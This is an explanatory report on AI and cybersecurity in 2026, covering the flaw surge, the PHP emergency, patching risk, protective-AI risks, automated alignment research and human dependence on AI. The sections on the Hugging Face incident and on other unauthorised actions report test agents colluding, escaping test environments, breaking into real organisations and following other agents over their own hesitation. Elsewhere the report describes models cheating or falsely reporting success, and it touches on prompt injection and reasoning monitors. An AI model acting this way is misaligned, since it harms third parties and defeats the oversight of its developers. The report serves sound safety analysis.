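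AI saved these engineers time. They used it to build a set of automated tests in less than a day, a job they thought would otherwise have taken several weeks. But Trail of Bits had also committed its entire security research staff to the project. Nobody has compared the results with what the same people would have achieved without AI, so it is hard to know how much AI contributed.

### More flaws, but how many more attacks?

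VulnCheck's count of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13. Another count, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Some of the increase comes from VulnCheck and the software platform GitHub adding old records to the catalogue of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Epoch AI (2026) also warns that organisations differ greatly in what they report.

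Microsoft's monthly update repaired a record 622 flaws in July, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026). The October update repaired more than 1,400, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the November update repaired over 1,000, according to Clubic. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that October's total was higher than Microsoft's for any previous full year. It also compares these repairs with the flaws that attackers are known to have used.

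| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft repairs that users must install | 1,209 | 4,265 |
| Repairs to Google's Chrome browser on computers | 270 | 3,686 by October |
| Flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed attackers had used | 245 | 283 so far |

CISA's count of exploited flaws has risen by only about 16%, while the number of flaws disclosed has doubled. The gap will probably narrow, because the year isn't over and evidence of attacks often emerges months later. VulnCheck, which uses a broader definition, finds that attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%, which implies that the number exploited has roughly doubled too. Both figures count flaws rather than victims, and criminals could use one flaw against a single company or thousands.

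Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that a September analysis by Google found that flaws AI discovered were more likely than others to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine over a network. So the increase isn't limited to trivial mistakes. However, researchers may be using AI to look for the most serious kinds of flaw, so the pattern may reflect their choices as well as the models' abilities.

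The flaws are also present in software that people use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (2026) reports that the median number of serious known flaws in programs running on rented cloud computers rose from four in May to 16 in November. The data come from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Most of these flaws were probably already there in May, but they are more dangerous now because attackers can read about them.

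### The PHP emergency

The best-documented case of the year involves PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. In 2024, after an outside audit, a programmer working for the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of the language's development, found signs of a serious flaw. Nobody could show how an attacker would use it. Several repairs were possible, but each risked breaking other software, and the security team repeatedly failed to reach the consensus it needed to choose one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

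AI helped end the argument. The security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet on July 30 and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security firm Wiz reported it on August 24. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a Wiz researcher said the flaw had gone unrepaired because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Three discoveries within two weeks also made it more likely that attackers would find the flaw soon.

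People still took ten weeks to prepare the repair for this flaw and a related one. Staff and contractors paid by the Foundation eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The Center for AI Safety credits Patch the Planet with leading the work. The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan describes how volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý provided repairs for older versions that PHP no longer supports. AI helped check and sort incoming reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every repair. Between July 1 and mid-October, the maintainers also published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

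The maintainers planned to publish the fixes at 14:00 UTC on October 22, but information about the vulnerability leaked two days early. The times below come mainly from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) and, for one company's response, from HYVOR's *Incident Log* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online, along with false rumours about their severity |
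| 19:30 | The maintainers warn the public and bring the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of an attack, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
| October 21, 03:12 | Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, has a temporary defence running |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time |
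| 14:00 | The maintainers publish the repairs |
| 15:40 | HYVOR, a company that uses PHP, learns of the problem and disables the affected features |
| 17:47 | A repaired version of the package HYVOR uses becomes available |
| 18:35 | HYVOR restores full service |

HYVOR was fast, but of the four hours and 35 minutes after the release, it spent only 48 minutes installing the repair and restoring its services, and the rest unaware of the problem or waiting for another group to prepare a package. Many organisations had a harder time. About 73% of PHP installations were running versions without official support (Tom's Hardware, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, 2026), so their owners had to upgrade, find an unofficial repair or remain exposed.

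Governments responded within hours. The US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told website owners to install the fixes or go offline. Britain took 32 government services down, mostly as a precaution, and Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its advice. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline that day (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Switching off a website, like halting a stock exchange, usually costs little and is easy to reverse, so officials could act before they knew how bad the danger was.

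Attackers also moved quickly. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw within 45 minutes of the release, and eventually millions. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded one attempt four days before the repairs. Someone may have found the flaw independently, or learned of it from one of the people preparing the repair.

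Yet three weeks later only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Some specialists concluded that the danger had been overblown, because attacks that work in a laboratory often fail on real servers, which differ in their setup. Others warned that intruders may have stolen passwords before the repair and could use them later. The repairs, Cloudflare's filters and the shutdowns must also have stopped some attacks, but nobody knows how many.

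### Successful attacks

The PHP flaws were one of several emergencies during "Black October". In the same week, browser makers had to block faulty security keys from an Indian issuer, and GitLab and Oracle repaired severe flaws in widely used programming tools. AI probably helped find most of these problems.

According to the Center for AI Safety, Reuters reported on October 19 that one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. Two days later, Microsoft said a hacker had automated attacks on hundreds of organisations, though it's unclear how many succeeded. These attacks are worrying because one person could run so many at once. Saboteurs also disabled refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but nobody has confirmed that AI played a part.

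Google reported in May that it may have prevented an attack by discovering a flaw that attackers planned to exploit on a large scale. Since successful prevention leaves few traces here too, the public record probably makes AI look somewhat better for attackers than it is, even though some victims never notice a break-in or keep quiet about it. The net effect is harder to judge because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if neither side had AI.

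### Did repairs cause the November outages?

In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. Hendrix and Faler cite a *Wall Street Journal* report suggesting that the rush to install software fixes was breaking systems. This is plausible, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

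If one repair in 2,000 caused a serious outage, a company that installed 100 a month, roughly Microsoft's average output in 2025, would have about a 5% chance of an outage each month. With 1,400 repairs, as in October, the chance would be about 50%. Real repairs come in batches that companies can test together, so the risk may not grow this fast. But companies have less time to test when attackers move sooner.

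There is little direct evidence that patching caused the recent outages. Reports blamed internal problems, not hackers, for the failures at Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that "unintended consequences of patching and configuration changes" were partly responsible. He may know a good deal from his customers, but he also sells products to people worried about this problem. Large organisations have outages in ordinary months too, so investigators would have to match the start of each outage with a particular change and compare the number of failures with months that had fewer repairs.

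Installing every update immediately is also risky, because attackers sometimes hide malicious code in updates. Datadog found that 60% of the organisations it studied were running some outside software less than a day old. It recommends waiting a little, since people usually detect tampered software within hours. Waiting is sensible for a routine update but could be disastrous for one like PHP's, so someone has to decide which updates can't wait. CISA dropped its fixed deadlines in June and now tells organisations to start with flaws attackers are already using and machines anyone can reach over the internet.

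### Will defenders win in the long run?

Software contains a finite number of old flaws, and each one is gone for good once it is repaired everywhere. Developers can also use AI to check new code before they release it. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in part of Chrome, three of which were caught and repaired within days of being introduced. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Google executive Francis deSouza expects code to become harder to attack than ever, after "a critical window of risk". Anthropic expects much the same. In November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, saw signs that the surge of repairs prompted by AI had already peaked.

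Formal verification could give defenders a more lasting advantage. People describe a program and its requirements in mathematics, then prove that the program meets them for every input. Ordinary tests try a program only on examples. A program whose input is a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Anthropic announced on October 22 that it had used formal verification on more than 100 open-source libraries, which are collections of code shared by other programs, and had found flaws that trillions of test runs had missed.

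Until recently, proving that software meets its specification was too laborious for most programs. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of code. It took around 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for Linux's core, which has more than 30 million lines, would take about 69,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work, and a computer can check each step of a proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

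Sundararajan, who works on formal verification, explains that people would still have plenty to do. They have to decide whether the mathematical description captures what they want, because a program can perfectly meet the wrong requirement. The description also leaves out details of the real machine, so a proof doesn't rule out attacks that exploit them. For example, a proof that only someone with the right password can open a file doesn't help when an employee gives the password away.

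The supply of flaws may also not run out soon, because better models keep finding subtler mistakes. The number of findable flaws may grow even as the total falls. Sam Altman expects AI to find weaknesses in hardware, which are often much harder to repair than those in software. According to the Center for AI Safety, he no longer thinks people can "just patch all the bugs" and wants a different approach to defence. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, thinks defenders need to hold on for about 18 months. Neither man bases his prediction on a published model, and both men's companies sell AI for security.

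For the next year or two, installing repairs seems likely to limit defenders more than finding flaws does. Bank of America has brought in 1,000 contractors to install repairs, but most organisations can't afford to do the same. Anthropic plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards repairing them and getting the repairs installed. AI could do more of the testing and installation, but organisations would have to trust it with live systems.

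Much of the useful work doesn't require advanced AI. A second login step can make a stolen password useless, and a server that exposes less to the internet gives attackers fewer ways in. In October Clinton urged security teams to ask their boards for help immediately, "not for ai, for the basics". The PHP team has begun to decide by majority instead of consensus, a change that might have saved months if made in 2024. Governments and companies that depend on free software could pay more people to maintain it. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

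Some devices will never receive a fix, however quickly AI writes one. The supermarket controllers involved in the French sabotage include a model whose maker stopped issuing fixes in March, and Clubic advises owners to keep it off the open internet and plan to replace it. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, is due to require makers to provide security updates for as long as people are likely to use a product, normally at least five years. It will do little for equipment already on sale before then.

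## Can the AI systems used for protection become a danger themselves?

An AI system that watches a network or repairs its software needs wide access to the machines it protects, so it can do a lot of damage if it goes wrong. Critics object that relying on AI lowers the danger from attackers, accidents or disease but creates a new danger from the AI itself. Some go further and say that this leaves society no safer overall.

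### Adding up the risks

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, who study risk and public policy, set out a way to test such claims in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). They compare the target risk, which is the danger that officials want to reduce, with countervailing risks, which are dangers that the remedy creates. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% and AI defence halves it. If the AI adds a danger of 0.3% a year, the total yearly risk falls to 0.8%. If it adds 0.7%, the total rises to 1.2%. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63% without AI, 55% in the first case and 70% in the second.

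Past remedies have often prevented more harm than they caused, but not always. American regulators blame airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes for about 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008, many of them children, but they estimate that airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. About 450 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, though some would have developed it anyway. Whether AI merely moves risk is also an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems.

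Comparing probabilities alone can mislead if the two dangers differ in severity. Suppose AI removes a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people and adds a 0.3% chance of one that kills all eight billion. The chance of disaster falls, but the AI prevents only 5,000 expected deaths a year and adds 24 million. Humanity could also recover from the first disaster but not from the second. Conversely, a defence that caused frequent short outages might be worth having if it prevented one irreversible loss.

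Graham and Wiener also ask who bears the new risk. They use "risk transfer" more narrowly, for a remedy that moves the same danger from one group of people to another. For example, a company that tests a dangerous product to protect its customers may endanger its neighbours.

The main difficulty is measuring the added risk. By the usual statistical standard, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only an added risk above about 26% a year, while the test above requires distinguishing 0.3% from 0.7%. People therefore have to judge the worst dangers from smaller failures and from an understanding of how AI defences could go wrong.

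### How new risk gets in

A protective AI system can be misaligned without being hostile. AI systems often learn to get a good score in a way their developers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a company scored a security system by how few alerts remained open, the system might learn to close alerts without investigating them.

Correlated failure is harder to notice because each organisation may look safe when examined alone. Suppose ten banks each have a defence with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the defences are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same AI model and the fault lies in the model, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but an economy can cope with one failed bank much more easily than ten. Sharing a model may still make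 sense if it is much better than the alternatives.

Organisations can also share a weakness through a supplier. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) describes Irregular, a firm that builds imitation networks so that AI companies can safely test their models' hacking skills. In the summer of 2026, some of these networks turned out to be connected to the real internet. Irregular's clients included Anthropic and OpenAI, so one supplier's mistakes affected the safety tests of two rivals.

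Attackers can also take over a protective system. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-monitoring software. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers used it to get into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Replacing such software with AI gives attackers another way in, called prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in an email or web page that the AI will read. AI systems sometimes obey instructions that a human guard would be unlikely to follow.

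### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a safety test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack so that it could decide which safeguards they needed before release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

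Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw, then retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Most of what followed came from agents working on these 198 tasks.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would reject answers obtained that way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly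 to look for information about the scoring. OpenAI's software did not check how an agent had got its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea after another objected. But over 90% of the agents active at the height of the attack joined it, and Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a person. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An attacker who could post such messages might have used them to take control of some agents.

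| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | One OpenAI team, but the people who led the July security response did not know how important this was |
| July 4 | Overloaded an internal OpenAI service | OpenAI's security staff, who repaired the service and let the tests resume |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board | Nobody at the time |
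| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which locked them out on July 13 |
| July 19 | Gained control of an OpenAI research system | OpenAI, which linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen passwords and keys by the time OpenAI asked it to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

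The agents obtained some internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or data. The incident was a risk transfer in Graham and Wiener's narrower sense, because OpenAI ran the tests to make its products safer and Hugging Face suffered the break-in.

AI also detected the attack and might have prevented it. OpenAI has a system that uses AI to read agents' reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later ran the system on the records and concluded that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after it knew what to look for.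 It now requires this monitoring for similar tests. After the most serious alerts, staff should stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

It is still unclear why the models behaved this way. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during training, and suspects that training agents to work in teams contributed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work, and this could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company excluded these questions.

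### Other unauthorised actions

Other organisations soon reported similar behaviour. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency). A few days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in its own computer-security tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). Some of these actions affected real people and organisations (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). In August, OpenAI discovered another such case, the break-in at Australia's Medicare.

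Origo's Hungarian report *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes a smaller case in October involving ARTEX, a defensive AI tool that looks for security flaws. While a security researcher was testing it, ARTEX left its test environment and copied customer records from WorkOS, an American technology company. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system five days after the first break-in, when the copying had already finished. The researcher came forward and said it was an accident and he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool was responsible, but nobody has published how it got out.

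Nobody knows how common such incidents are. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but this is unconfirmed. Most of the known cases come from tests in which people told agents to hack something, often with weaker safeguards than customers get, so they probably overstate the danger from an AI that answers emails. These cases are more relevant to security agents, which need the same hacking skills and often work for hours without supervision.

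### Trusting the helper

People could use AI to find and correct misaligned behaviour in other AI, but they would have to trust the AI that does the checking. This problem matters most for superintelligence, because a leading proposal for making it safe is to let AI do most of the safety research. Today's models would help make the next generation safe, that generation would help with the one after, and so on. If each generation had a 95% chance of judging the next correctly, the chance of ten correct judgements in a row would be about 60%.

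In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if no AI deliberately sabotages it. People can check the answers to some research tasks, such as whether a proof is valid, but other tasks call for judgement, and people's judgement may be consistently wrong. For example, researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to judge how well its behaviour in harmless tests predicts what it would do.

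Nineteenth-century physicists made a similar mistake when they widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Later experiments showed they were wrong, and the error did little harm in the meantime. In AI safety, the first clear sign of an error might be a dangerous model already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues think that errors in AI research will be harder to catch than errors in human research. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which teaches the systems to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes no person would make, produce more work than people can read, and may eventually use arguments nobody can follow. They already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed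 success 29% of the time.

Many studies done by AI may also share one flaw. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is safe, and that each of ten studies is twice as likely to be reassuring if the model is safe as if it is not. If all ten are reassuring and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, they count as one study and the chance is 33%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model may share many more. Bowkis and colleagues show a way the plan could fail but not how likely that is, because they have not measured how much more often AI researchers make undetected errors.

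The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to trust AI in this way. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word). Even if each record were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators could not have done the work in the time they had without AI, so they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. They didn't catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

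### Can people check the helper?

People don't have to trust an AI system if they can check its work, and checking is sometimes far easier than doing the work. In 2020, mathematicians found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number with a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Anyone with a laptop can multiply the two factors and confirm the answer in a fraction of a second. Formal proofs about software are also easier to check than to produce, and so are many reports of security flaws, because an engineer can reproduce the attack. It is much harder to check a claim that a model would behave well in a situation nobody can safely create.

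Developers can also have several AI systems check one another. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, both miss 5%, which is still better than one checker alone. Having a choice of models also helped Hugging Face when the commercial ones refused to analyse the attack. But models from different companies may share mistakes, and they may cooperate when they should be checking each other. Agents running on two different OpenAI models worked together in the attack.

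Narrow tools avoid much of the problem. A program that looks for nuclear tests may mistake an earthquake for an explosion, but it can't break into another company to improve its score. Using a general agent for a job that a narrow tool can do adds risk for little benefit. However, narrow tools can still share a flaw or fall under an attacker's control, as in the SolarWinds case. Defenders also need general agents for some work, such as reconstructing an unfamiliar attack from 17,000 recorded actions. People can then limit what the agent may access and how long it may run. OpenAI found that the agents behind the July attack had mostly used unusually large amounts of computation on their tasks.

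### Automated safety research

The best evidence that AI can make other AI safer comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study partly done at Anthropic. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small, publicly available models. The faults included agreeing with users' false beliefs, lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

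Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score, then shared their results and tried again. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests, which favors methods that improve all the results and gives zero to a method that fails to improve one of them. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect result on one test and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents.

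The top-scoring methods improved results on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the repairs were partial, and the agents closed roughly a quarter of the gap to a perfect score on the test for agreeing with false beliefs.

The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts and was probably partly due to luck.

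Another experiment came closer to the plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a safety audit covering only the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training.

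Chen and colleagues found that their automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. However, the same model that ran the agents also confirmed the cases of cheating, so it might have missed tricks that it was inclined to use itself. The agents also didn't try very hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might be more difficult to catch.

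These results are compatible with the warning from Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that people already knew how to measure. Automated researchers need a test to work towards, but OpenAI created its test of whether agents would break into infrastructure only after the July attack. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which faults a new model will have, and building software that turns a few examples of a new fault into a test. The software could help prevent a repeat of an incident, but only the predictions could help before anything has gone wrong, and nobody has shown that they work.

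## What happens to people and governments that come to depend on AI?

An AI system can do what its developers intended and still leave its users worse off. People may stop checking its advice, or lose the ability to work without it. Governments that depend on AI also depend on whoever supplies it, and they may come to need their own citizens less.

### Following a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, but much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to win the radiologists' trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced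 radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Good medical AI makes few mistakes, so doctors have few to follow. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists adopted its mistake in 12 of those, or 0.2% of all readings. Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases, but pathologists were generally reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first opinion, whether or not the advice was right.

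Showing doctors an AI's sources helps them but can mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw an AI's answers with its sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time when they saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, and only 35% of the time when they thought a source supported it. Officials who receive AI advice with sources might make the same mistake.

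On average, though, AI often helps. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and did 44% less reading. But as AI improves, it becomes harder for a human checker to make the results more accurate. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a doctor catches half of its mistakes. If she also wrongly overrules more than about 2.6% of its correct answers, they will be less accurate together than the AI alone. Hospitals would then have a reason to let the AI decide, even though the doctor is the only person who might notice when it goes badly wrong.

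### Losing skills, or never learning them

Doctors who use AI regularly may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel during some colonoscopies, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

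The fall is unlikely to be chance alone, but something other than AI may have caused it, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, an outside expert, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

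A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before AI and 30.0% after its removal. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range appears to rule out a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different types of growth.

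Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, and may have become less attentive when it was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so their attention could have recovered. But the order of the three phases was fixed, and the less experienced doctors might have improved with practice, which would hide some loss of skill.

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers worked on two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half could use an AI assistant, which did not make them significantly faster. On a later quiz without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where part of the work took place. The gap was largest in debugging, which people need to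 supervise code written by AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Those who asked it for explanations or concepts averaged 65% or more, while those who left most of the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40%. Each group had only a few people, and more motivated learners may have chosen the better methods. But larger experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found, across trials with 1,222 people, that people did better while they had AI, but then did worse without it and gave up more often.

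These experiments are too short to show what happens over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show what people accomplish with AI, but not what they could do alone. A profession could therefore lose its skills slowly without anyone noticing. If 4% of its remaining experts retired each year and no newcomers reached their level, half would be gone after 17 years, even if no individual expert became less skilled.

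### When states and companies need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) applies the worry about dependence to whole societies, starting from the claim that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and enough consent to rule without constant resistance. In August 1980, for example, Polish shipyard workers went on strike, and a communist government that had never held a free election agreed to let them form an independent union.

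AI could do most of the work in companies and governments more cheaply than people. Each company or ministry would have a reason to replace its staff, because rivals that did so would get ahead. Governments would then raise more of their money from AI companies and less from wages, and could run offices and police forces with few employees. People would lose much of their power to bargain by withholding their work.

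If people lost influence in one part of society, they could also lose it in others. Companies that no longer depended on workers would have more money for lobbying, and AI-generated news and entertainment might persuade people to accept the change. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control over their future without a sudden takeover or openly hostile AI, and they would count that loss as an existential catastrophe.

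Countries that live off oil offer a partial test of how governments treat citizens they depend on less, because oil revenue reduces their need for taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, using data that tracked individual countries over many decades. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A government that depends less on taxing its people may therefore treat them worse, but strong institutions can apparently prevent this. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so they can't show what would happen if governments needed almost nobody.

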